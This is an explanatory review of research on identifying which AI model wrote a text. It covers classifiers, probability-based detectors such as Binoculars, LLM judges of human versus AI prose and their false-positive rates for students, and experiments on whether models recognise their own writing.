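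GPT-6 Astra now uses the dash far less than people do, so OpenAI evidently can reduce it. That doesn't show where the habit came from, because a company could train away a habit that came from old books just as well as one that came from raters. As a more useful test, Freeburg suggests comparing the base and post-trained versions of a model that overuses the dash. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can do that for GPT and Claude.

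## Classifiers that identify which model wrote a text

A trained classifier's accuracy sets a lower limit on how much evidence of authorship a text contains. If a classifier can identify the model that wrote a text but that model can't recognise the text as its own, the model failed to use evidence in the text.

### Training a program to name the chatbot

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. All five answered the same prompts, so a classifier couldn't identify the chatbot from the subject of its answer.

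The classifier starts as an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represent its wording and meaning. The researchers added a final layer that converts those numbers into five probabilities, one for each chatbot. They then trained the classifier on the first 512 tokens of 10,000 answers per chatbot, adjusting it to give the correct chatbot a higher probability. On answers not used in training, it identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two chatbots, accuracy was at least 97.2% for every pair.

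The classifier needed little text to identify the model. With only the first token, its accuracy was about 50%, because each chatbot tends to open with particular words, such as "Certainly" for ChatGPT. Accuracy levelled off at around 256 tokens.

The method also identified which of four small open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) wrote a text with 96.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. Classifiers trained on answers to one collection of prompts were still right 88 to 99% of the time on three other collections. Telling the models to write one short paragraph lowered the accuracy only to 93.0%, and telling them to use plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Sampling methods were much harder to tell apart. When one Llama model answered under different methods, a classifier could distinguish between two of them at most 59.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

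The base versions of the four open models were harder to tell apart, at 87.3%. Post-training moves the grammar of different models in the same direction, away from human prose, but it also seems to give each model its own habits. The comparison is imperfect because the base models continued web pages while the others answered questions, and the researchers sampled the two groups differently.

### What survives when the text changes

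To find out where the evidence lies, Sun and colleagues altered the answers of the five chatbots and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| Version of the text | Accuracy (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| Same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting kept, all words replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
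| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words in a text destroys its grammar, rhythm and argument, and leaves only how often each word occurs. Those frequencies were nearly enough to identify the model. Claude, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chatbots. Mosteller and Wallace used the same kind of evidence on the *Federalist Papers*. A much simpler classifier that counted only words and pairs of words reached 85.5% accuracy. "Such as" and "overall" were among its most useful clues for ChatGPT, as were "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

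GPT-4o mini paraphrased, translated and summarised the texts. Because accuracy stayed above 90% on the paraphrases and translations, Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than the exact choice of words. The results on shuffled texts suggest instead that the same information is present in several forms, since the classifier does nearly as well when shuffling destroys the argument as when paraphrasing changes the words. A paraphrase also keeps the order of the points, the approximate length and many of the words. The Chinese translations are better evidence that content matters because they contain no English phrasing, although length and layout may still help the classifier.

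These figures also apply only when the investigator knows about the rewriting and has thousands of rewritten examples to train on. They don't measure how well a classifier trained only on original answers would work on paraphrases.

A harsher test combined several alterations. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, had eight models from different families answer 799 prompts, and trained simple classifiers on features such as layout, grammar and wording:

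| Version of the text | Accuracy (guessing: 12.5%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
| One third of the sentences paraphrased | 77.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Openings, endings, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased, then the same removals | 55.9% |

Accuracy on the original texts was lower than in the earlier experiment, probably because there were more models to choose from and far fewer answers to learn from. Classifiers that used only layout and length lost the most accuracy, falling from 52.4% on the original texts to 23.1% after all the alterations, while those that used only wording fell from 80.1% to 53.9%. Paraphrasing removes much of the evidence, but a classifier can still identify the right model more than half the time when a text has lost its layout, its punctuation and much of its wording.

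### Plot and structure instead of wording

Two studies from 2026 classify texts without using their wording. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, began with 10,272 published short stories. For each story, a model worked out a writing prompt that could have led to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from that prompt. The stories average nearly 5,000 words.

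The researchers then turned plots into data in four steps:

1. GPT-5.1 fills in a form for each story, with entries for characters, events, setting, order of events and so on.
2. For 100 of the prompts, it compares the forms of all six versions and notes where they differ.
3. From these notes it proposes multiple-choice questions, such as how often the story jumps in time. After merging duplicates, 304 questions remained.
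4. Gemini 3 Flash answers every question for every story, and a classifier learns from the answers.

For the main result, the researchers dropped 47 questions that touched on style, which left 257 about the narrative.

*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) applied the same method to commercial web pages. The human texts were 2,250 blog posts from 268 companies, all archived before ChatGPT, and the same five models wrote posts from briefs based on them. The 203 questions cover things like what evidence a post offers and how it addresses the reader, and 176 of them are about structure. Madler had removed another 11 because their answers changed when only the formatting changed. No company appeared in both the training and test sets, so the classifier couldn't rely on a firm's house style.

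Both studies report macro-F1 for telling AI from human text. F1 combines precision (P), the share of texts given a label that deserve it, with recall (R), the share of texts deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for AI texts and the F1 for human texts. Accuracy would be misleading here because AI wrote five of every six texts. A classifier that labelled every text "AI" would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 45%.

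| Structural features only | StoryScope | SlopShape |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human (macro-F1) | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| AI or human after rewording (macro-F1) | 93.9%, from 95.5% (Gemini stories only) | 96.1% |
| Naming the source among six (accuracy; guessing: 16.7%) | 68.4% | 68.6% |

Narrators explained the theme outright in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones, and 79% of AI stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of human ones. The typical AI blog post states its thesis and outlines its structure before the first section, then restates the thesis at the end. The models also differed from each other. GPT used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44 to 55% for the other sources. Events escalated less in Claude's stories than in those from any other source.

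For the rewording test in *StoryScope*, Gemini edited 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults. In *SlopShape*, all five models edited their own posts, and on average 73% of the 13-word sequences in a post disappeared. The small losses show that the features measure something other than wording. But Madler told the models to keep every claim, fact and link, so the test left most of the structure in place by design. Reorganising a post might cause larger losses. Neither study reports how well the classifier identifies the model after rewording.

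Some of the gap between AI and human texts may arise because a company's writer knows its customers and history, while the models had only a short brief. That could explain why human posts mention more specific dates and periods. Identifying which model wrote a text doesn't have this problem, since all five models worked from the same briefs. Madler runs a company that sells services to make web pages more visible in AI search, though the study's code and prompts are public.

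Classifiers that use the words did much better on unedited text than those that use only structure. In *StoryScope*, the best word-based classifier identified the source of 99.8% of the stories. Structure alone therefore contains less evidence about the author, but it is harder to edit away.

### Using a model's own probabilities

A detector can also work without labelled examples of AI text. Language models learn from similar data, so one model usually assigns high probability to the words in another's prose. The simplest detector would label any text as AI-written if a model assigns its words high probability on average.

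This detector fails when the prompt is unusual. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The detector receives only the answer, and an astrophysicist capybara is very surprising without the request. Measured with the open model Falcon, the passage's average surprise was 2.20 nats, well above the average for both human and machine texts, so the detector would have attributed it to a person.

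Their detector, Binoculars, compares the surprise of a text with the surprise to be expected at the same positions. It uses two closely related models, the base version of Falcon and its post-trained version. Call the probabilities they give to a candidate token v at position i *p*ᵢ(v) for the base version and *q*ᵢ(v) for the post-trained one, and call the token that actually comes there xᵢ. The score is

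B = Σᵢ [−ln *q*ᵢ(xᵢ)] / Σᵢ [−Σᵥ *p*ᵢ(v) ln *q*ᵢ(v)]

The numerator is the text's total surprisal under the post-trained model. The denominator is what that total would be on average if the base model had chosen each token. Dividing both by the number of tokens makes the numerator the logarithm of the perplexity and the denominator the logarithm of what Hans and colleagues call the cross-perplexity.

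Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and", the post-trained model gives four candidates probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected surprise is the post-trained model's surprise at each candidate, weighted by the base model's probabilities: 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 1.31 nats. This position alone would score 0.92 / 1.31, or 0.70, if the text continues with the first candidate, and 1.76 if it continues with the fourth. Human writers choose unlikely words more often, so their texts average about 1, and Binoculars labels anything below 0.901 as AI. The capybara passage scored 0.73 because its surprise, though high, was lower than the expected surprise of about 3.0 nats.

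Binoculars was not trained on ChatGPT text, but in news, creative writing and student essays it detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. Its score measures whether a language model would be likely to produce a text, so it can also flag famous human texts. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and when Hans and colleagues tested 11 famous texts, Binoculars classified three as AI-written.

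Binoculars did badly on the newer stories in *StoryScope*, with a macro-F1 of 55.9%, perhaps because Falcon dates from 2023 and is too different from the models of 2026. Madler replaced Falcon with a pair of small Qwen models and got 78.2% on the blog posts. Paraphrasing can also weaken detectors of this kind. In an older experiment that Madler cites, it cut the share of AI texts detected by DetectGPT, which also uses probabilities, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

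Probabilities can also identify which model wrote a text, which Binoculars doesn't do. The method uses a separate language model to represent each candidate, and picks the candidate whose language model gives the text the highest probability. *kNNProxy* (2026) built these stand-ins from samples of each candidate's text and identified the right one of four older models 84% of the time. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) trained a separate language model for each model family, because a classifier that predicts the author directly may learn clues that fail on new kinds of text. A chat model that tries to recognise its own writing can compute the probability it gives a text, but the method also needs the probabilities other models give it, which the chat model can't compute.

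### Which models are hard to tell apart

Models from the same family are the hardest to tell apart. Sun and colleagues distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. Modarres and colleagues got between 61% and 72% on pairs of Llama models, where guessing gives 50%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports identifying the family behind a text 80.4% of the time, but the individual model only 49.6%. A model that recognises its family's style well could therefore still mistake a related model's text for its own.

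How well a classifier tells model families apart depends on the genre. In the stories, the structural classifier mainly confused Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. Each source had 1,377 stories in the test, and between Gemini and DeepSeek the classifier misattributed 222 stories in one direction and 207 in the other. When it misattributed human stories, it most often chose Kimi (46 stories). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most recognisable plots of the five models, with an F1 of 77%, but its blog posts were the least recognisable, with an F1 of 54%. GPT-5.4's blog posts were the most recognisable.

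Even chatbots with no special training can name the company whose model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, showed them stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight companies. The chatbots usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

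Desai and colleagues suggest that the reason may be distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's output. Another possible explanation is that Claude and GPT are better known than Kimi, so a chatbot has probably seen far more of their text in training and may name the most similar style it knows. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they trained a classifier on answers from five of six models and then tested it on the sixth model's answers. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and most of Claude's and Gemini's too. The classifier had to choose a model it knew, so these results show which style was closest but don't establish whether one model was trained on another's text. When Grok was among the options, a classifier distinguished its answers from ChatGPT's 97.7% of the time.

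### Training on another model's text

Experiments show that a model can acquire another's style. Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained two copies of the same Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both cases the example answers determined the style far more than the base model did. However, the models were small and had none of the later training with rewards that commercial chatbots receive.

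Imitation doesn't make a student identical to its teacher. Modarres and colleagues compared three distilled models with their teachers, again with 50% for guessing:

| Teacher | Student | Accuracy at telling them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Minitron 4B | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Minitron 8B | 99.6% |

These results are compatible with the UltraChat experiment, which compared two students of the same teacher with each other, because both students may fall short of their teacher in similar ways.

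It is harder to establish whether the whole industry is converging. *Beyond Via* applied Sun and colleagues' classification method to abstracts by older and newer versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, and reported that the differences between models are narrowing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Developers who train on several teacher models to get more variety may therefore get less than they expect. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites evidence that student models inherit and amplify their teachers' lack of diversity.

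Models can grow more alike in their writing and still be easy to identify. In *StoryScope*, the five AI models' stories fell in a common region of the feature space, and a model's stories were on average 1.6 times as far from the human stories as from another model's. The classifier still identified the source of two-thirds of the stories from plot and structure alone. Opus 5.5 achieved 98% on recent texts from the three largest American developers, which makes it unlikely that their models' writing has converged very far.

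## Language models judging whether a text is by a human or an AI

The chatbots of 2023 couldn't tell AI prose from human prose, though some teachers relied on them to do so. Claude Opus 5.5 can often tell which company's model wrote an AI text, without being trained for the task.

### Asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay

In May 2023 an animal science instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce copied his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. The Sun Journal reports that he then emailed the class to say everyone would get an "X", for incomplete. According to Inside Higher Ed, he planned to give a zero to anyone he found guilty. The university later confirmed that nobody failed the class because of the accusations. Several students cleared their names, one admitted using ChatGPT, and several others chose to write a new assignment.

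Reddit users tried the same method on the instructor's own writing. According to TweakTown's *Professor fails his entire class after ChatGPT told him they all cheated*, ChatGPT said an extract from his dissertation on pig farming "could indeed have been generated by a language model like ChatGPT". ChatGPT also claimed to have written his email to the class. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs recalls an assistant professor at the University of San Francisco who advised colleagues to paste in student work and ask "Did you write this?" The professor later blogged about how many false positives this produced.

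ChatGPT couldn't remember other conversations, so it could only guess from the style, and models of that time were bad at guessing this way. If a chatbot labels 90% of AI essays and 90% of human essays as AI-written, it catches most cheats, but the label doesn't make it any more likely that a particular student cheated.

### From guessing to over 90%

In June 2026 n8programs tested successive models to find out when this changed. The chief executive of Pangram, which sells an AI detector, suggested the idea, and the company paid for the model calls. Each model saw 50 human and 50 AI passages and had to give a one-word verdict on each. The passages came from a Pangram dataset that pairs human passages with AI versions of them. Where possible, n8programs turned off reasoning, which many newer models write out before they answer.

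GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 49% of the time and GPT-4 52%, no better than guessing. Among models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 62%, Claude Opus 4 69% and GPT-4.1 71%. By early 2026 the GPT and Claude lines had both passed 90%. Alibaba's Qwen Plus line rose from 55% to 83% between two versions released two months apart. The test used only 100 passages, so a score can be off by up to ten points either way, and the order of the 2025 models is uncertain. The overall rise is much too large to be due to chance.

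Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, found a similar rise, and none of them works for a detector company. They had 15 models write 1,000 texts each to match 1,000 human ones, then asked every model to label all 16,000 texts. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to a collection in which AI wrote 10% of the texts:

| Models judging | AI texts labelled AI | Human texts labelled AI | Accuracy | Chance that a text labelled AI is AI |
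|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 17% | 13.0% | 52.0% | 13% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 57% | 36.5% | 60.5% | 15% |
| 2026 | 91% | 3.6% | 93.7% | 74% |

The oldest models labelled most texts human, whoever had written them. The middle group caught more AI texts, but mainly because it labelled more texts AI, including human ones. Accuracy among the 2026 models ranged from 84% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 99% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and having written a text gave a model no consistent advantage in detecting it. The 2026 models missed 13.4% of the texts by 2026 models, about twice the share they missed among older models' texts.

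Desai and colleagues tested 72 models, some as recent as November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents. Accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-4o had scored 72% in the test by Yuan and colleagues, so the exact figures depend on the texts and the prompt. This study is also linked to Pangram, which employs one of its authors and donated credits.

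Many of the test texts were public and may have been in the models' training data. But on 200 stories that postdate the training data, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. The best models not trained for detection now match trained detectors on ordinary AI text. In a 2026 test by the research institute Epoch AI, however, Pangram's trained detector missed about 10% of AI passages that imitated a human author's style.

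### What GPT-4 learned from eight examples

To find out why the early models failed, n8programs put a few labelled examples in the prompt before the question (few-shot prompting), with no further training. With four human and four AI examples, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. Newer models gained less because they already did well without examples. Accuracy with examples stayed nearly flat from about GPT-5.1 until GPT-5.5, which reached 99%.

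n8programs concludes that the early models lacked exposure to AI text, not ability. GPT-4's training data came mostly from before the web filled with AI prose. By contrast, Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of quality-filtered web text from August 2026.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 could detect differences between the two kinds of passage, since eight examples would hardly have helped otherwise. It is less clear that lack of exposure had been the problem. Yuan and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT-4 labelled almost every text machine-generated. A model that does this scores about 50% on a balanced set, even if it rates the AI texts as more likely to be machine-generated than the human ones. An equal number of examples of each kind could correct this bias without teaching the model anything about AI style. The examples also came from the same dataset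 as the test passages, so GPT-4 may have learned quirks of that dataset. Examples from a different dataset would have helped to rule this out.

A harder test gives the exposure theory some support. n8programs kept only passages that Qwen 3.7 Plus had misjudged twice, then drew a balanced set of 763 human and 763 AI passages. These are the results without reasoning:

| Model | No examples | Eight examples of each kind |
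|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.8% | 96.2% |

The examples cut GPT-5.5's lead over Sonnet 4.6 from 14 points to about two. Reasoning helped less, adding a few points for GPT-5.5 and almost none for Sonnet 4.6 once it had examples.

Newer models are also more capable in general. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between detection accuracy and an index of overall capability. Exposure and capability have grown together, so this correlation can't show which one improves detection. Their results on human authors are more informative because they compare how well a single model recognises different authors. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of Reddit comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by people who had not posted there. A model recognises a person's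 style better when it has probably read more of their writing, and the same could be true of AI prose.

### Readers who know AI prose

Experience makes a similar difference in people. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine native English speakers to judge nonfiction articles. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and the other half were written by AI to the same headlines. On the first 60 articles, the four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing identified 57% of the AI articles, but also labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI. The five who often used chatbots for writing identified 93% and wrongly flagged 3%, though they had received no training or feedback. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average,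 compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and thought people make fewer grammatical mistakes than models. The experts knew which words models overuse, and that people make more mistakes. They also noticed that journalists repeat "says" where models use "notes" or "explains". One expert looked for typical AI names, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's did include an Emily or a Sarah.

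The five experts judged 300 articles in all, including some that OpenAI's o1-pro had written with instructions to avoid the clues the experts relied on. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, which was AI-written. Individually they were less reliable. Their false-positive rates ranged from 1.3% to 12% and averaged 5.6%. One expert caught none of the 30 disguised articles after taking contractions and slang as signs of a human writer.

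Voting works because the experts looked for different things and so made different mistakes. If five readers each wrongly flag 5.6% of human articles, and do so independently, at least three will flag the same article only about 0.16% of the time. The vote produced no false positives, but it was tested on only 150 human articles, so the true false positive rate could be as high as about 2%. The researchers also recruited four of the experts to resemble the first, who had done almost perfectly, so most people who use chatbots for writing may not be as good.

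Russell and colleagues also turned the experts' clues into a guidebook for GPT-4o. When given the guidebook and told to reason first, it caught 78% of the AI articles, up from 71%, but its false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 10.7%. It caught only one of the 30 disguised articles. Written advice helped GPT-4o much less than labelled examples helped GPT-4, though the two tests used different texts.

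### Two hundred honest students

On the hard set, GPT-5.5 with reasoning wrongly labelled 35 of the 763 human passages (4.59%) as AI. At that rate, a teacher who used it to check one essay from each of 200 students, none of whom had used AI, could expect it to flag about nine of them. If the errors were independent, the chance of it flagging nobody would be 0.9541²⁰⁰, about 1 in 12,000, and an honest student would have a 21% chance of being flagged at least once over five essays. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same students, whose natural style resembles a chatbot's.

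n8programs considers this rate unacceptable even for casual use. It probably overstates the risk for ordinary essays, since every human passage in the set had already fooled another model. But rates vary enormously with the model and the kind of text. Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, gave GPT-4o real coursework from a programming course in Auckland. It labelled 16.8% of the students' reflective pieces AI, and 66.7% of their one-sentence answers. For one-sentence answers that GPT-4o had written itself, the figure was only 30.4%, and it fell to 3.4% when the prompt had asked for answers that sounded like a student's. On those short answers, a teacher would have done better to reverse the verdicts.

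At the other extreme, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged just one of 9,687 English texts in the tests by Desai and colleagues, while still detecting 97% of the fully AI-generated ones. These are the expected numbers of false accusations in the class of 200 at each rate:

| Judge and texts | False-positive rate | Students accused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, students' one-sentence answers | 66.7% | 133 |
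| Average expert reader, articles | 5.6% | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning, hard set | 4.59% | 9 |
| Average 2026 model in the test by Yuan and colleagues | 3.6% | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, English texts | 0.01% | 0.02 |

Carbon may mistake human writing for AI more often when the writing is new. It flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and at that rate it would flag one student in the class. Nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may have been correct.

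An essay that a student wrote and a chatbot only polished is harder to judge. Desai and colleagues counted a text as AI prose if a model had edited it at all, and the lightest edits they included typically changed about 2% of the words. Fable 5.2 labelled 81% of the texts with human ideas and AI prose as AI, compared with 96.5% of fully AI texts. In an informal test that n8programs describes, the writer Adam Kucharski had GPT-5.5 "improve" ten of his own stories, and Claude's verdict changed from human to AI for five of them. A student whose essay is correctly labelled as AI may therefore have used a chatbot only in ways the teacher allows.

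A model's explanation of its verdict isn't reliable evidence either. In the analysis by Yuan and colleagues, the older model Mixtral mentioned coherence in 83% of its explanations when it correctly identified an AI text, and in 86% when it mistook one for human. Opus 5.5 sometimes argues that a text must be human because it contains a date from before chatbots. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

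## Asking models to pick out their own text

Models can tell AI prose from human prose more easily than they can tell their own prose from another model's, and experiments on the second task have had mixed results. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that GPT-4 picked out its own news summaries at a rate well above chance. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent self-recognition in ten models, and *Know Thyself?* found hardly any in ten newer ones. In 2026, however, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always identified its own words in a guessing game called Mirror-Window.

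| Experiment | What the model sees | Who wrote the rival text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (2024) | Two summaries, or one | Other models and people | GPT-4 well above chance, weaker models near it |
| Security questions (2024) | Two, three or five answers | Nine other models | Models choose the best answer |
| Ten-model test (2025) | One text | Nine other models | Near chance |
| Mirror-Window game (2026) | Two growing lists of single words | Other models, or the same model | Opus 4.6 nearly perfect, except in the hardest versions |

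In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in several formats to find the reasons for the disagreement. The same model could do very well in one format and no better than chance in another.

### Two summaries of the same article

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles from two collections that already had human summaries. The models had to write a single sentence for each article in one collection and three or four short highlights for each article in the other. The researchers then showed each model an article with its own summary and one from another source, and asked, "Can you tell me which summary you wrote?"

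Models often favour a position, such as the first option, whatever it contains. The researchers therefore asked each question twice with the order swapped. The score is the average probability that the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 is chance:

| Model | One-sentence summaries | Highlights | Chose the same position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 31% and 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 58% and 62% |
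| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 83% and 100% |

Llama 2 chose between the highlights by position every time. GPT-4 often did so too, but when it chose the same highlights in both orders, it was right 96% of the time. For the one-sentence summaries, the figure was 78%.

The rival mattered as well. All three models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its summaries from GPT-4's. The researchers also showed the models one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it. To get a score for each rival, they divided a model's confidence that its own summary was its own by the sum of its confidence for the two summaries:

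| Rival | GPT-4, one sentence | GPT-4, highlights | GPT-3.5, one sentence | GPT-3.5, highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Claude 2 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.60 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Llama 2 scored within 0.005 of chance at telling its own text from any rival's. GPT-4 scored highest when the other text was written by a person, but it could do that just by knowing how AI prose reads. Its scores were lower when the other text came from another model, but still above chance (0.5), so GPT-4 probably had some knowledge of its own style.

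That knowledge may not have extended to other kinds of text. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on ten-sentence fables, where GPT-4 was right less than half the time and GPT-3.5 did better.

### What fine-tuning adds

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a little extra training on pairs of summaries of 500 articles, with the correct answers, and tested it on different articles. Its score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 on the one-sentence summaries and from 0.48 to 0.96 on the highlights. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, it still scored about 0.75.

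What GPT-3.5 learned from training on pairs of highlights also applied to Claude 2, although the pairs included no text by Claude 2. After this training, GPT-3.5 scored 0.81 against Claude 2 when judging single summaries. The results for Llama 2 are less clear, because the paper reports over 90% accuracy for both models after training, but Llama 2 never scores above 0.80 in the detailed results.

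The training shows that the summaries contain evidence of who wrote them and that GPT-3.5 could learn to use it, but not that GPT-3.5 could already recognise its own style. St. Amand and colleagues trained the small open model GPT-OSS 20B to label a Qwen model's text as its own. Its accuracy at this task rose by 23 percentage points, even when they trained it on pairs and tested it on single texts, or the other way round. Because a model can learn to identify another model's text as its own, good performance after training is poor evidence that it could recognise its own text beforehand.

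### Choosing the best answer

Davidson and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, to write security questions like those some banks use to check customers' identities. Each model wrote 500 questions meant to help it tell its own answers from another model's. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without being told what they were for. The researchers removed answers that named a model or company, then asked each model to pick out its own answer from two, three or five.

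Some of the questions were sensible, such as one that asked the model to choose any entity and describe three of its unique attributes. That question has no correct answer, so each model's habits can easily show in its response. A less useful one asked how many times the letter "e" appears in a sentence, where all correct answers look alike. The models did no better on questions they had written themselves than on those written by other models.

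Getting one right out of five is harder than getting one right out of two, so the researchers needed a common scale. They assumed that a model gives each answer a score that varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the answer with the highest score. The model's own answer scores higher by X on average. With two options, the chance of picking it is

accuracy = Φ(X / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If X is 0, the model is guessing. If X is 1, it finds its own answer 76% of the time among two, 63% among three and 49% among five. A score of 49% with five options can therefore reflect the same ability as 76% with two. For many of the models, the results with different numbers of options agreed once converted to this scale.

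Several models were right more than half the time, which looks like self-recognition. Others were right well below half the time, which guessing can't explain, so they must have detected some difference between the answers and consistently chosen the wrong one. Davidson and colleagues found that weaker models tended to pick the answers of stronger models, while stronger models picked their own. The order of preference resembled public rankings of model quality, apart from GPT-4. It stayed much the same when models were asked which answer they preferred, with no mention of authorship.

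The models seem to have picked the answer they judged best as their own. A strong model that does this will usually identify its own text correctly without recognising it. The same habit could hide a weak model's ability to recognise its own text, because the model would pick its rival's answer whenever that answer was better.

St. Amand and colleagues tried to separate the two. They had 21 models write replies to 250 prompts for summaries, conversation, computer code and answers to sensitive questions. As a measure of quality they used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In pairs, the results fit roughly this line:

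accuracy ≈ 0.60 + 0.15 × (model's rating − rival's rating) / 100

Against a rival rated 100 points lower, the expected accuracy is 75%. Against one rated 100 points higher it is 45%, worse than guessing. The difference in rating explained only about a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy, however, and the line is at 60% when the ratings are equal. These are the estimates for some of the models against an equally rated rival, where 0.5 is again chance:

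| Model | Choosing from a pair | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is better at recognising its own text than its raw scores show. It scored below chance on several kinds of text, mostly because nearly all the models it was compared with were better. With the difference in quality removed, it scores 0.64.

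These estimates depend on a single overall rating. A model can be better at summaries or code than its rating suggests, which would make it look as if it recognised its own work. St. Amand and colleagues also compared only models rated within 20 points of each other. Some models still scored above chance, but few pairs were that close, and many of those were from the same developer. The evidence for recognition beyond what quality explains is therefore fairly good for a few models, such as Opus 4.1, and weak for many others.

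### One text at a time

Models find it harder to judge a single text than to choose from a pair, as the table shows. One reason is that a pair offers about twice as much text and lets the model compare styles directly. Another is answer bias, a tendency to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the text. A model that rarely says it wrote a text must still choose one from a pair, but on single texts this bias can hide almost all of its ability to recognise its own writing.

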